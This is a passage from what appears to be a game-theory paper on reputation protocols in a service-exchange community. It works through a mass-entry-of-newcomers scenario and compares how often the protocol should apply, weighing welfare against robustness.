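4. **Mass entry of newcomers.** Double the membership in one period. If newcomers start at 1 but refuse requests until they have learned the rules, half the community consists of members who don't serve. The incentive for established members is then about 1.8 if the protocol applies every period, and below 1 in the other two versions. If newcomers start at 0, as in the whitewash-proof protocol that applies FF/DF in one period out of three, the share rated 0 jumps from 28 to 64 per cent. Servers who see the influx coming have an incentive of only 0.61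 in the period before it. Announcing in advance that FF/DF will apply throughout the influx raises this to 1.83.

The 30 per cent draw has the highest welfare in the table but fails after small changes in any of the conditions. Using the protocol in half of all periods lowers that welfare by 0.26, but the protocol still works when nearly half the members ignore the rules. This is probably the better version to launch in a community whose members and error rate are still uncertain, and the operator can lower the frequency after measuring both.
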